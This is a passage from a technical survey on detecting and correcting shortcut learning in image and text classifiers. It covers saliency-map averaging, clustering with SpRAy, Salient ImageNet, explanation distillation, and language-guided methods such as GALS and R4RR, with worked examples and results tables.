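| Ordinary | 82.0% | 71.0% | 51.5% | 47.5% |
| Penalty on background gradients | 82.5% | 71.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
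| Object removed, gap tiled with background | 81.9% | 58.8% | 46.5% | 45.9% |
| Object removed, gap filled by a generative model | 80.5% | 68.7% | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Background pixels shuffled | 83.5% | 73.8% | 57.1% | 53.3% |
| Generated fill, shuffled background and penalty | 81.9% | 72.5% | 58.0% | 55.5% |

Changing the background helped more than removing the object, and it improved accuracy even on the original pictures. Chang and colleagues suggest that the pictures with changed backgrounds provide more examples of each object. Combining the methods gave the best result when backgrounds came from the next class, 8 points above ordinary training.

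MaskTune, which needs no annotated objects, raised accuracy on random backgrounds from 75.6% to 78.6% in its own ImageNet-9 test. This gain isn't directly comparable with the 5.6 points from shuffling because the starting accuracies differ by 24 points. Decompose-and-Compose is closer to the factual pictures because it also puts an object on a new background, but it has to infer the object's position from the map.

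### Artefacts and lost evidence

Every edit leaves traces that a classifier can learn from. In the ImageNet-9 experiment, the tiled fill hardly changed accuracy on original pictures but lowered it by 12 points on pictures whose backgrounds were exchanged within the same class. The test sets with exchanged backgrounds also contain tiled backgrounds, so the classifier probably learned to treat visible tiling as a sign that the object was missing.

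A mask's outline can also reveal what it hides, as when a grey patch has the shape of a duck. Chang and colleagues therefore removed objects with rectangular boxes, even though precise outlines were available. Masks made from coarse maps such as Grad-CAM have blurrier outlines, but they also hide part of what lies next to the target. For example, a mask over the water around a swimming bird may cover its feet and part of its body.

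The position of a mask can also become a shortcut. Suppose the first classifier recognises horses by the source tag in the lower left corner, as in the Clever Hans example. Blacking out the tag leaves a black corner that appears mostly on horse pictures, so the second classifier can use the corner instead. Its training loss would be low, but new pictures would not have the black corner. On MNIST this risk is small because a black mask matches the black background. On photographs, filling the masked area with plausible surroundings should reduce the risk, although the fill can leave patterns of its own.

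Masked images also differ from the images the first classifier was trained on. Ismail and colleagues replaced salient pixels in MNIST digits with either the black background or the average grey. Accuracy fell at different rates for the two fills, so a drop after masking depends on the fill as well as on the evidence removed. This affects Decompose-and-Compose, which uses the rise in loss on partly hidden images to decide how much of an image to keep.

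Some shortcuts are spread across the whole image, so masking any part of it leaves the same clue everywhere else. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues mention cameras and medical devices that shift the colour of every pixel almost imperceptibly.

### Learned masks without annotation

Recent work tries to learn the mask together with the classifier. In 2026, Hong, Chen and colleagues, in *From Attribution to Action*, presented ALIGN, which trains a small network called a masker to mark the relevant region of each image. The mask $M$ has values between 0 and 1, and the masker minimises

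$$\Big(f_y(x\odot M) - f_y(x\odot(1-M)) - 1\Big)^2$$

where $f_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct label. The loss is lowest when the classifier is certain of the label from the marked region and gives it no probability from the rest. Two further terms keep the mask small and smooth. After a period in which the classifier trains alone, the two networks take turns. The masker learns from a fixed classifier, and then the classifier learns to predict the label while matching its Grad-CAM map to the mask.

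Hong and colleagues argue that poor masks can make a classifier worse, and that general segmentation models sometimes mark the surroundings instead of the object. When they blurred everything outside the mask, all five classifiers they tested were more accurate with ALIGN's masks than with those from Segment Anything, a widely used segmentation model.

That comparison does not show that the masks mark the object. The masker learns to keep whatever helps a classifier identify the correct label, which can include a predictive background. In the invented lake picture, the classifier that relies on water gives "waterbird" 95% from the water alone and 73% from the bird alone. The masker's loss is about 0.61 if it marks the water and 1.49 if it marks the bird, so training would push the masker to mark the water, and the classifier would then learn to match its map to the water. ALIGN shares this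 weakness with saliency-guided training, and because it starts without a masker, the classifier has time to learn an easy shortcut first.

Hong and colleagues report higher accuracy than six other methods, including saliency-guided training, on most parts of VLCS, which combines photographs from four collections. They also report gains on Terra Incognita, which has pictures from four locations. Both datasets are useful for testing a change in surroundings, but neither has a planted shortcut whose influence can be measured separately. Dominoes would be a stricter test because the ERM classifier's saliency map highlights the digit, and a masker trained on that classifier would probably highlight it too.

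## Combining maps over batches and datasets

Masks and gradient penalties can use each image's map separately, but a single map is noisy. Input gradients often mark scattered pixels that aren't part of the object or anything recognisable around it. Mitchell and colleagues expect noise and very weak features to average out over all batch updates, leaving the first classifier's map "dominated by meaningful features".

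A feature is "meaningful" here only in the sense that it regularly influences the classifier. Averaging saliency maps over many images can distinguish such a feature from one that matters by chance in a single image. Since a classifier may regularly use both core and spurious features, averaging cannot tell them apart.

### What survives an average

Suppose 100 pictures of horses all have a source tag in the same corner. Each picture's saliency map has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 at every position. The tag and the horse each add a gradient of 1 where they appear, but the horses are spread evenly over 25 positions across the pictures.

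Averaging $n$ maps divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so with 100 maps it falls from 1 to 0.1. The tag keeps its mean of 1, ten times the noise. The horse appears at each of the 25 positions in only four pictures, so its mean there is 4/100, or 0.04, which is below the noise. The average map therefore shows the tag clearly but not the horse, although the classifier relied on both equally in every picture.

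A larger dataset would make the horse partly visible again. With 10,000 pictures, the noise falls to 0.01, so the horse's mean of 0.04 shows up as a faint smear 25 times weaker than the tag. Averaging over more pictures shrinks the noise but leaves weak, regular features the same size.

The horse's absence from the average map could help the two-classifier technique, because a second classifier trained against this map would avoid the tag and remain free to use the horse. But averaging highlights features that stay in the same place, whether or not they are spurious. If the photographers had always centred the horse and the tag had moved around, the average would have highlighted the horse instead. Lapuschkin and colleagues give a real example in which the maps for individual pictures of ships highlight the wheelhouse, the sails or the bow, but their average highlights only the centre of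 the image.

Averaging signed saliency maps over both classes can also completely cancel a feature that counts towards the correct label in one class and against it in the other. Delzer and Bender trained a classifier to recognise smiling faces in pictures with a watermark, which was usually bolder on the smiling ones. A bold watermark counted as evidence for "smiling", so it counted against the correct label when the person was not smiling.

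The table extends the horse example to two classes of 50 pictures each. Each map explains the correct label, and the tag and the object have gradients of 1 in one class and −1 in the other. The first row repeats the single-class case.

| How the maps are combined | Corner tag | Object, at one position | Position with no influence | Noise in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, 100 pictures of one class | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.10 |
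| Signed, both classes together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Absolute values, both classes together | 1.17 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Signed, each class separately | 1.00 or −1.00 | 0.04 or −0.04 | 0 | 0.14 |

Taking absolute values before averaging prevents the cancellation, but it also stops noise from canceling. Normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1 has an average absolute value of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, and adding more pictures does not lower it. The average at the tag is only 0.37 higher. Averaging each class separately keeps the full contrast but leaves fewer pictures in each average.

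All of this assumes that the noise in one map is independent of the noise in the next. Averaging does not remove errors that every map shares. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, observe that saliency maps tend to score the edges of objects highest, a bias that would remain after averaging.

### Averaging through the weight updates

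The published loss of UnLearning from Experience compares the two classifiers' maps image by image and contains no average map, so any averaging has to happen through the updates to the second classifier's weights.

Let $a_i$ be the first classifier's normalised map for image $i$ and $b_i$ the second's. The explanation loss over a batch of $n$ images is the mean of $\|a_i + b_i\|^2$, which is zero when the maps are opposites. If the second classifier had the same map $b$ for every image, this would split into two parts:

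$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|a_i + b\|^2 = \|\bar{a} + b\|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|a_i - \bar{a}\|^2$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the first classifier's average map. The second part contains the noise and does not depend on $b$. It makes the loss larger but has no effect on the weights, so training would pull the second classifier towards the opposite of the average map, as Mitchell and colleagues expect.

A deep network's map can vary from image to image, however. Suppose the first classifier's score for one pixel is 0.9 in one picture and 0.3 in another. A second classifier that gives the pixel the same score in both pictures does best with −0.6, which leaves a loss of 0.09 per picture. One that can tell the pictures apart can bring the loss to zero by giving −0.9 and −0.3, but it then copies the variation with the opposite sign instead of averaging it out.

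The noise in an input gradient is the network's actual sensitivity to each pixel in a given picture, not measurement error, so a second network with the same architecture might learn to predict part of it. The more closely the second classifier can follow the first one's maps, the less it averages out their noise. Repeated passes through the data should increase the averaging, since the first classifier is also changing and produces a somewhat different map of the same picture each time.

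In the last-layer version, the gradient of a logit is the same for every image, so the only variation to remove is between training steps. The argument about noise therefore matters most for the experiments with pixel gradients, which use digits and Waterbirds models trained from scratch.

Developers could instead average each set of maps before comparing them, which would be a looser requirement. If the first classifier scores a pixel 0.5 in each of two pictures, the second classifier's target is −0.5 in both. Scores of −1 and 0 would average −0.5 but miss the target in each picture.

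### Clustering maps instead of averaging them

A single average also hides a shortcut that only some pictures contain. If the tag appeared on 20 of the 100 horse pictures, its mean would drop to 0.2, although it might decide the outcome in all 20. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced, sorts the maps into groups of similar ones. Its input is a trained classifier and the relevance maps for many pictures of one class, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. The procedure has four steps:

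1. Compute a relevance map for every picture.
2. Shrink the maps to a common small size, which speeds up the analysis and removes some noise.
3. Connect each map to the maps most similar to it, and divide the resulting network of connections into clusters.
4. Present the clearest clusters to a person.

The third step uses spectral clustering. Delzer and Bender describe a version in which two connected maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ have the similarity

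$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With $\sigma = 1$, maps at a distance of 1 have a similarity of 0.61, and maps at a distance of 3 have a similarity of 0.01. The method collects these values in a matrix $S$ and computes $L = I - D^{-1}S$, where $D$ contains each map's total similarity to the others. If the maps form two groups with no connections between them, $L$ has two eigenvalues of zero. With a few weak connections, the second eigenvalue is slightly above zero and the third is much larger. The number of eigenvalues before a large gap therefore suggests the number of clusters. The eigenvectors for those eigenvalues give each map a short list of coordinates, which an ordinary clustering algorithm can use to group the maps.

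SpRAy found four clusters when applied to the classifier that used source tags to recognise horses. In one, the relevance was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The other two showed the source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones.

SpRAy also revealed a shortcut that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand. Their deep network accepted only square images, so they had padded the others at the borders. The padding on pictures of aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, like the sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output. They had added the padding while preparing the data, so a search of the original photographs would not have found the shortcut.

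### From one class to a thousand

A person can inspect the clusters for 20 classes, but hardly for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) therefore ranked the classes by how well their clusters separate. They gave a class a high score when the maps within each cluster were similar and the clusters were far apart, and averaged the score over several ways of dividing the same maps into clusters.

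They tested the score on ten versions of MNIST. In each version, they coloured a fifth of the images of one digit and left all other images white. They then measured the trained network's accuracy on test images that all had that colour. Six of the ten networks had a high score, and five of these six had an accuracy below 30% on the coloured images, so they had clearly learned the shortcut. The network for the digit 8 also tended to classify coloured digits as 8, but its score was close to zero, so SpRAy missed this shortcut.

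On ImageNet, Anders and colleagues checked by hand the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. They compared the scores with their own judgement of which clusters looked suspicious. A very high score was a good sign of an artefact, but the score was almost uninformative among the other classes, and even a very low score did not guarantee that a class was free of artefacts.

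The artefacts included a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, the heads of mannequins wearing stoles, and a grey border around pictures of mountain bikes. The "carton" class had two watermarks, one of which was the Chinese characters that Li and colleagues later used in their ImageNet tests.

Anders and colleagues also clustered relevance scores from layers inside the network, where a feature can have the same representation wherever it appears in the picture. For swimming trunks, the clusters separated best at one of these inner layers. The two most distinct clusters contained valid pictures of swimming trunks, and only the third showed a likely shortcut, men's bare upper bodies. A program that treated the most distinct cluster as spurious would have trained the network away from recognising swimming trunks. Anders and colleagues conclude that a person has to make the final decision.

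### Using the clusters in training

Once a person has identified a suspicious cluster, the pictures in it can be labelled as containing the spurious feature. Anders and colleagues used such labels to add the artefact to pictures of other classes, then continued training the network. If a watermark appears on all kinds of pictures, it no longer predicts the class "carton".

Unlike most of the two-classifier experiments, their ImageNet comparison includes a control network, which received the same additional training on unaltered pictures. They then tested both networks with the artefact on every picture. The network trained with the artefact did clearly better for the Chinese watermark and for a jigsaw-puzzle pattern, where its accuracy recovered to about 50% while the control's collapsed. The garbage-truck watermark formed a distinct cluster but hardly affected either network, so there was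 little to correct.

The labels can also define a direction in the network's features. A linear classifier learns to separate pictures with the artefact from pictures of the same class without it, and its weights, scaled to length 1, give the direction $v$. A layer added to the network then replaces the features $h$ by

$$h' = (I - vv^{\top})h + vv^{\top}z$$

where $z$ is the average for pictures without the artefact. If $v = (1, 0)$, $z = (0.5, 1)$ and a picture has the features (3, 2), the result is (0.5, 2). The first feature no longer varies between pictures, and the second is unchanged.

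This needs little or no retraining, but Delzer and Bender point out that it alters every picture, including those without the artefact. It works only if the core features are roughly orthogonal to $v$. It also removes the feature for all classes, including any for which the feature is legitimate evidence.

Delzer and Bender examined whether SpRAy can replace group labels more generally. On small datasets with very strong spurious correlations, they ran each correction method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. They report that SpRAy works poorly when the features are complex or the groups are very unequal in size. This is a serious limitation because the smallest group is usually the one a developer most needs to find. In Waterbirds, for example, the few maps for waterbirds on land may not form their own cluster.

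### Features that people label

Averages and clusters of pixel maps both depend on where a feature appears in the image. *Salient Imagenet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) avoids this by averaging the activity of a network's internal features. A feature in the layer before the output can respond to a horse anywhere in the picture, so all 25 positions in the invented example would contribute to the same average.

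Their method starts from the ImageNet training pictures and a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small changes designed to mislead it. Earlier studies had found that the features of such networks are easier for people to interpret. The network has 2,048 of them, and Singla and Feizi rank their importance for each class by

$$\text{IV}_{i,j} = \bar{r}_j(i)\,w_{i,j}$$

where $\bar{r}_j(i)$ is the average activation of feature $j$ over the pictures that the network assigns to class $i$, and $w_{i,j}$ is the weight connecting that feature to the class. If a water feature has an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4 for some duck, its importance is 0.8. A beak feature with an average of 1 and a weight of 0.6 has an importance of 0.6 and ranks below the water.

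The ranking still measures only influence, so people have to judge whether each feature is spurious. For each of 232 classes, Singla and Feizi selected the five most important features and showed each feature to five paid online workers. The workers saw the five pictures that activated the feature most, with the responsible regions highlighted, and versions of those pictures altered to activate it even more. The altered pictures helped when the highlighted region was ambiguous. In one case the region covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered pictures made clear that the feature responded to the wires.

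The workers decided whether the feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of them chose a separate object or the background, Singla and Feizi recorded the feature as spurious. Of the 1,160 features, 160 were spurious, spread over 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious.

Singla and Feizi then applied each judgement, which was based on five pictures, to the 65 pictures of the class that activated the feature most, using the feature's activation map as a mask. To check this step, they asked workers to compare the five of these 65 with the strongest activation and the five with the weakest. For 152 of the 160 spurious features (95%), most workers found that the maps marked the same thing in both sets. The finished dataset contains 52,521 pictures.

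Researchers can use these masks to test other classifiers by changing the pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of pictures of drakes (male ducks) before Singla and Feizi added random noise to them. Noise concentrated in any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise concentrated in any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. The amount of noise varied with the size of the region, but the pattern was similar when Singla and Feizi made the amounts comparable.

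The dataset could supply the masks that Ross and colleagues needed for their gradient penalty, without anyone drawing them by hand. It would not cover every shortcut. The fourth and fifth most important features were spurious more often than the first three, so more spurious features probably lie further down the ranking. The method also starts from one network's features, and another network may use features that this one ignores. Singla and Feizi add that their approach may fail for signals without a location, such as a person's gender.

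The workers also used a fixed definition of "spurious" as anything outside the main object, so their labels would not suit a habitat classifier.

### Averages over named segments

Naming the parts of each picture is another way to combine maps from different positions. Hinns and Martens criticise SpRAy for grouping maps mainly by position, so that the same watermark in four corners would probably produce four clusters. The two clusters for the source tag on the horse pictures suggest that this criticism is right. OSCAR avoids the problem by requiring aligned images, which is practical for brain scans but not for holiday photographs.

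Their alternative, the Segment Attribution Table, needs a saliency map and a set of named masks for each picture. For three ImageNet classes, they asked ChatGPT to suggest twelve characteristic parts, such as the eyes and ears of a chihuahua, and edited the lists. A segmentation model then located those parts in every picture. The score of segment $i$ is the average of the saliency map $A$ over the pixels in its mask $M_i$:

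$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{1}{|M_i|}\sum_{p\in M_i} A_p$$

where $A_p$ is the map's value at pixel $p$ and $|M_i|$ is the number of pixels in the segment. Hinns and Martens take the absolute value of this average, rank the segments within each picture, and then combine the pictures.

Averaging within each segment before taking absolute values solves most of the earlier problem. If a segment has 400 pixels with independent noise of standard deviation 1, the noise in its average has a standard deviation of only 0.05. The absolute value of that noise is about 0.04 on average, compared with the floor of 0.80 for single pixels. Opposite signs in different classes no longer cancel, because the method has already removed the signs. Opposite signs within a segment still cancel, as Hinns and Martens intend, because they regard mixed signs as noise. With input gradients, this cancellation could hide a real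 influence, since a network that recognises stripes may respond positively to a brighter pixel on one side of an edge and negatively to one on the other.

The method can combine segment scores across pictures in two ways, which may rank the segments differently. Suppose a watermark appears in 20 of 100 pictures with an average score of 0.5, and a mane appears in all of them with a score of 0.2. Relative aggregation averages only over the pictures that contain the segment, so the watermark scores 0.5 and ranks first. Absolute aggregation counts a missing segment as zero, so the watermark scores 0.1 and ranks second. Relative aggregation is better for finding a rare shortcut, and absolute aggregation is better for describing typical behaviour.

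To see how early the tables reveal a shortcut, Hinns and Martens trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures. They varied the share of zebras with a watermark and tested each network on the test pictures with and without watermarks. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once about 15% of the zebras had one, while test accuracy hardly changed until the share exceeded 25%. As the share rose further, the watermark's average rank moved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, but the difference in accuracy between the two test sets grew from 3.6 to 50 points. The rank is therefore a sensitive way to detect a shortcut but a poor measure of how much harm it does.

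They found similar evidence on the Biased Action Recognition photographs. They compared a network trained on the usual backgrounds with one also trained on some unusual ones. The second network gave more importance to the person in all three activities they examined, but the person was the most influential segment in only one of the six combinations of network and activity.

Here people decide what counts as spurious twice, first when they choose the segment names and again when they read the table. Hinns and Martens replaced "neck" with "watermark" in their list of parts because they knew the watermarks were there. A developer who does not suspect a watermark might leave it off the list, and the table would then have no row for it. Hinns and Martens leave using the tables in training to future work, but suggest penalising the influence of unwanted segments or requiring that a person rank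 above a rock.

### Combining scores for words

Text needs no segmentation model, because the same word can be recognized wherever it appears in a sentence. A developer can score every word in every document and average each word's scores over the whole corpus. As before, frequency matters because averaging reduces noise. If the noise in a single score has a standard deviation of 1, the average for a word that occurs 400 times has noise of only 0.05. A word that occurs once may rank at the top by chance.

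Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, use such scores to collect the words that most affect a model's decisions. They compare several corpora to separate the genuine words from the spurious ones. For example, "brilliant" and the name of a successful director may both predict a positive film review, but only "brilliant" should still matter in reviews of kitchen equipment. They then check the candidates by replacing words with related ones and observing the model's output.

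The second corpus thus partly replaces the human input used for images. It provides the kind of additional information that Lin and colleagues proved necessary, but it can mislead. "Unfunny" is a genuine reason to dislike a comedy, but it can look spurious because it rarely appears in reviews of saucepans, while a shortcut common to both corpora would look genuine.

*Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (Du et al., 2021) uses a first model's word scores to train a second one. Du and colleagues found that language models tend to rely on words that are strongly associated with a label across the training set, and that they learn these shortcuts very early in training. They use both findings to calculate how much the first model relies on shortcuts in each training example, then train the second model to be less confident about the examples with the highest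 values.

This makes the signal robust to noise in individual word scores, but it discards the location of the shortcut. The second model learns to be less confident about a whole sentence without learning which word to ignore.

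## Copying the map of a trusted classifier

Most of the methods described so far use the first classifier's map to show the second what to avoid. Developers who already have a classifier that ignores the shortcut can instead train the second classifier to copy the first one's map.

Distillation trains one network to imitate another, usually by reproducing its output probabilities. But two networks can give the same output for different reasons. On a picture of a waterbird on a lake, a classifier that uses the lake can match the output of one that uses the bird. In *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024) therefore leave labels and outputs out of the loss and distil only the saliency map, a method they call explanation distillation.

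### How explanation distillation works

Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the two classifiers' maps for the same image and class. The loss is

$$d(g_1, g_2) = \frac{\|g_1 - g_2\|_1}{\sqrt{\|g_1\|_1\,\|g_2\|_1}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=0}^{M-1} d\big(\text{AvgPool}(g_1, 2^m),\,\text{AvgPool}(g_2, 2^m)\big)$$

The distance $d$ adds up the absolute differences between the maps and divides by their typical size. It is zero only if the maps are identical. Each training step runs as follows:

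1. Give the same image to both classifiers. The first one's weights stay fixed.
2. Choose a class to explain. Half the time this is the first classifier's most probable class, and otherwise it is one of the others at random.
3. Compute both maps for that class.
4. Shrink the maps by averaging over ever larger blocks of pixels, and average the distance over all $M$ sizes.
5. Update the second classifier.

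Explaining the less probable classes trains the second classifier to reject a class based on the same evidence as the first classifier. The block averages reduce noise and are an easier target to match.

In most of the experiments, Bassi and colleagues transfer the first classifier's last layer to the second as well as the map, and keep that layer frozen.

The loss has a single objective, so there is no weight to set between fitting labels and matching maps. Bassi and colleagues could therefore choose their settings without group labels, using only validation images that contained the shortcut.

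### Five kinds of map

They tested the method on three datasets in which every training image contained the shortcut:

- In their version of Coloured MNIST, each digit always has its own colour. The first classifier had learned from randomly coloured digits.
- DogsWithTies has photographs of two breeds, with a red necktie added to every Tibetan mastiff and a purple bow tie to every Pekingese. The first classifier is CLIP, which picks the breed by comparing the picture with the breeds' names.
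- COCO-on-Places shows objects pasted onto scenes, with a different kind of scene for each class. The first classifier receives the same pictures with random noise in place of the scene, while the second receives the originals.

The table gives accuracy on test images with the usual shortcut and on images where the shortcut points to another class, such as a Pekingese in a red necktie. Attention maps are sums of the squared activations of the last convolutional layer, and feature distillation copies activations inside the network.

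| What the second classifier copies | Digits, usual | Digits, swapped | Dogs, usual | Dogs, swapped | Objects, usual | Objects, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ERM) | 100% | 0.2% | 92.1% | 62.4% | 73.4% | 9.8% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 99.2% | 98.3% | 79.2% | 77.2% | 73.6% | 69.2% |
| Gradient times input | 98.7% | 94.4% | 70.3% | 67.3% | 24.7% | 14.9% |
| Input gradient | 98.2% | 87.7% | 68.3% | 72.3% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
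| Grad-CAM | not given | not given | 70.3% | 66.3% | 66.7% | 23.8% |
| Attention map | not given | not given | 82.2% | 78.2% | 83.1% | 57.4% |
| Features | 99.9% | 85.1% | 51.5% | 53.5% | 80.3% | 65.2% |
| Outputs | 100% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 75.2% | 84.7% | 52.4% |
| First classifier itself | 98.6% | 98.7% | 96% | 96% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

With layer-wise relevance propagation, the second classifier nearly matched the first on the swapped digits and objects. Ordinary output distillation also did far better than ERM. The first classifier's outputs probably contain information about shape, since it gives a badly written 3 different probabilities from a neat one, and colour cannot predict the difference. But output distillation was less stable. With a learning rate ten times lower, its drop from usual to swapped digits grew from 12.7 points to 37.5, while the drop for relevance propagation stayed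 at about 1 point.

On the objects, the classifier trained by output distillation scored 84.7% with the usual scenes, 13 points above the classifier it imitated. It probably gained the extra accuracy by relying on the scenes, since its accuracy fell to 52.4% when they were swapped.

The result for the dogs is much weaker. The test set has only 101 pictures, so the standard error of each score is about 4 points. Copying relevance propagation maps, attention maps or outputs worked about equally well on the swapped ties, and all three scored roughly 20 points below CLIP. Copying CLIP's maps was also difficult, so Bassi and colleagues trained the second classifier's last layer on CLIP's outputs and used the map loss to train the other layers.

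### Why relevance propagation did well

Relevance scores add up roughly to the classifier's output, so a second classifier that matches the map also has to match the output. An input gradient lacks this property, because adding a constant to the output leaves the gradient unchanged. Gradient times input comes closer, since it matches the basic version of relevance propagation in ReLU networks. Bassi and colleagues add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to that version:

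$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

where $z_j$ is the total input to neuron $j$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a neuron with a total of 1 passes on 99% of its relevance, while one with a total of 0.01 passes on half. Weakly active neurons, which add much of the noise, therefore affect the map less.

This constant probably matters most in deep networks. Relevance propagation scored 4 points higher than gradient times input on the swapped digits but 54 points higher on the swapped objects, where the second classifier was a much deeper network. The comparison on the objects isn't a fair one, because training on gradient times input was unstable and needed a learning rate 100 times lower.

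Grad-CAM and attention maps are computed at the last convolutional layer, not traced back to the input pixels. They locate evidence correctly only if each cell in that layer mainly reflects the part of the image at the same position. A network trained to produce a particular map can learn to violate this condition.

### Turning a description into a map

CLIP was a reasonable guide to the dogs because it already recognised both breeds. It is less reliable for a task like Waterbirds, where the labels "landbird" and "waterbird" are rare in ordinary captions. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (2022), use CLIP only to locate the bird and leave the classification to the second classifier. Their method, GALS, has three steps:

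1. Write a short description of what matters, such as "a photo of a bird".
2. Compute CLIP's similarity score between the description and each training image, and make a Grad-CAM map $A$ of that score, scaled from 0 to 1.
3. Train the second classifier with a penalty on its input gradients wherever $A$ is low:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,(1 - A_i)\right|$$

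where $m$ is the number of images in the batch. This is Ross and colleagues' penalty with a graded map in place of a hand-drawn mask. It allows the classifier to use the marked region but does not require it to use all of it, so a classifier that recognises the bird by its beak incurs no penalty. In a related version, Petryk and colleagues found that penalising evidence outside the map worked slightly better than matching the map.

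On Waterbirds, GALS's worst-group accuracy was 2.9 points higher than that of the next-best method tested, which gave the rarer class more weight. GALS led the next-best method by 15.2 points on a version of the dataset in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird was on land.

They then used the same training images to classify the background instead. With descriptions such as "a photo of a landscape", GALS had a worst-group accuracy of 80.2%, compared with 72.9% for ordinary training. Bird and background predict each other perfectly in these images, so the descriptions supplied the extra information that Lin and colleagues proved necessary.

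GALS also helped on less artificial data. When classifying people in photographs as men or women by appearance, an ordinary network labelled 28.6% of the women as men. GALS reduced this to 22.6%, but it also reduced the share of men labelled correctly from 83.6% to 79.8%.

### Right for the Right Regions

*Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification* (Yang, 2026), an undergraduate thesis from Brown University, changes both the map and the way the classifier learns from it. Its method, Right for the Right Regions (R4RR), uses maps from WeCLIP+, which combines CLIP with a second pretrained vision network to produce something closer to an outline of the object. The prompts name both the object and its typical surroundings.

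The second classifier's map is a class activation map, scaled from 0 to 1. The method turns both maps into probability distributions over the cells of a grid, $P$ for the guiding map and $Q$ for the classifier's, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\sum_u P_u\log\frac{P_u}{Q_u}, \qquad Q_u = \frac{e^{a_u}}{\sum_v e^{a_v}}$$

where $a_u$ is the classifier's score for cell $u$. Unlike GALS, this rewards using the whole marked region. Suppose a bird fills 10 of 49 cells and the guiding map marks exactly those. The penalty is 0.89 if the classifier's map covers the whole bird, 1.52 if it covers only one cell with the beak, and 2.45 if it covers only the background. It cannot reach zero, because scores between 0 and 1 never make one cell more than $e$, or about 2.7, times as probable as another.

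Yang compared the method with GALS and others, tuning each separately on Waterbirds and on Red Meat, a set of noisy photographs of five meat dishes. The table shows worst-group accuracy. In Red Meat and Decoy MNIST, the groups are the classes. AFR retrains the last layer with more weight on images that an ERM model predicts poorly.

| Method | Waterbirds, 95% | Waterbirds, 100% | Red Meat | Decoy MNIST |
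|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.2% | 40.3% | 48.0% | 0% |
| CLIP without further training | 44.1% | 43.8% | 5.6% | 0% |
| AFR | 90.4% | 38.4% | 58.2% | 0% |
| GALS | 76.0% | 57.2% | 57.0% | 26.9% |
| R4RR | 87.1% | 84.8% | 60.9% | 95.8% |

AFR does best when some training images contradict the shortcut, but it is slightly worse than ERM on fully correlated Waterbirds. R4RR scores only 2.3 points lower on the fully correlated version than on the version with some contradicting images.

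The better maps alone do not explain the gain. On fully correlated Waterbirds, the GALS loss with the new maps reached only 40.9%, while the new loss and schedule with GALS's maps reached 76.2%. In this schedule, Yang trains on the labels alone before adding the map loss, and applying both from the start lowered worst-group accuracy from 84.8% to 63.4%. On Red Meat, however, the new loss with GALS's maps scored 52.3%, below GALS.

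R4RR still depends on knowing about the shortcut. Yang chose settings using the Waterbirds validation images, which show each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds. For Decoy MNIST, the background prompts included "corner" and "patch", which describe the decoy.

### Where the trust comes from

Developers need a reason to believe the first classifier's map is good. In Bassi and colleagues' digit experiment, the first classifier had learned from randomly coloured digits, but anyone who has those could train the second classifier on them directly. Copying is more useful for pictures of objects, because the first classifier works only when the scene has been removed, and its accuracy drops from about 70% to 15% on unaltered pictures. The second classifier doesn't need the scene removed from every new picture. Training on objects with shuffled backgrounds, as Chang and colleagues did,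 would be a useful comparison.

CLIP is trusted because its training pictures are varied, but it still relied on the carton watermark that Li and colleagues found. In Yang's experiments, its worst-group accuracy on the ordinary version of Waterbirds was 27 points lower than ERM's. A map of CLIP's evidence for "waterbird" would therefore be a risky target, more so than a map for "bird", which only has to show where the animal is. Petryk and colleagues warn that CLIP may also have learned social stereotypes from the web.

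Yang tested the effect of map errors by inverting 15% of the guiding maps, so that they marked the background. Worst-group accuracy on fully correlated Waterbirds fell only from 84.8% to 84.0%. Occasional errors seem to do little harm when the other maps are right, but the test did not cover a guiding classifier that makes the same mistake throughout. Yang acknowledges that the second classifier may inherit such errors.

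### What distillation keeps and loses

Even a reliable first classifier may not pass on its robustness. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) trained models with eight methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts, then distilled them into models of the same size or smaller. They used two text datasets and two image datasets, including Waterbirds. The second model usually relied more on shortcuts than the first. On average, the two models' scores differed by 5.1 points on ordinary test data and 7.3 points on data where the shortcut fails.

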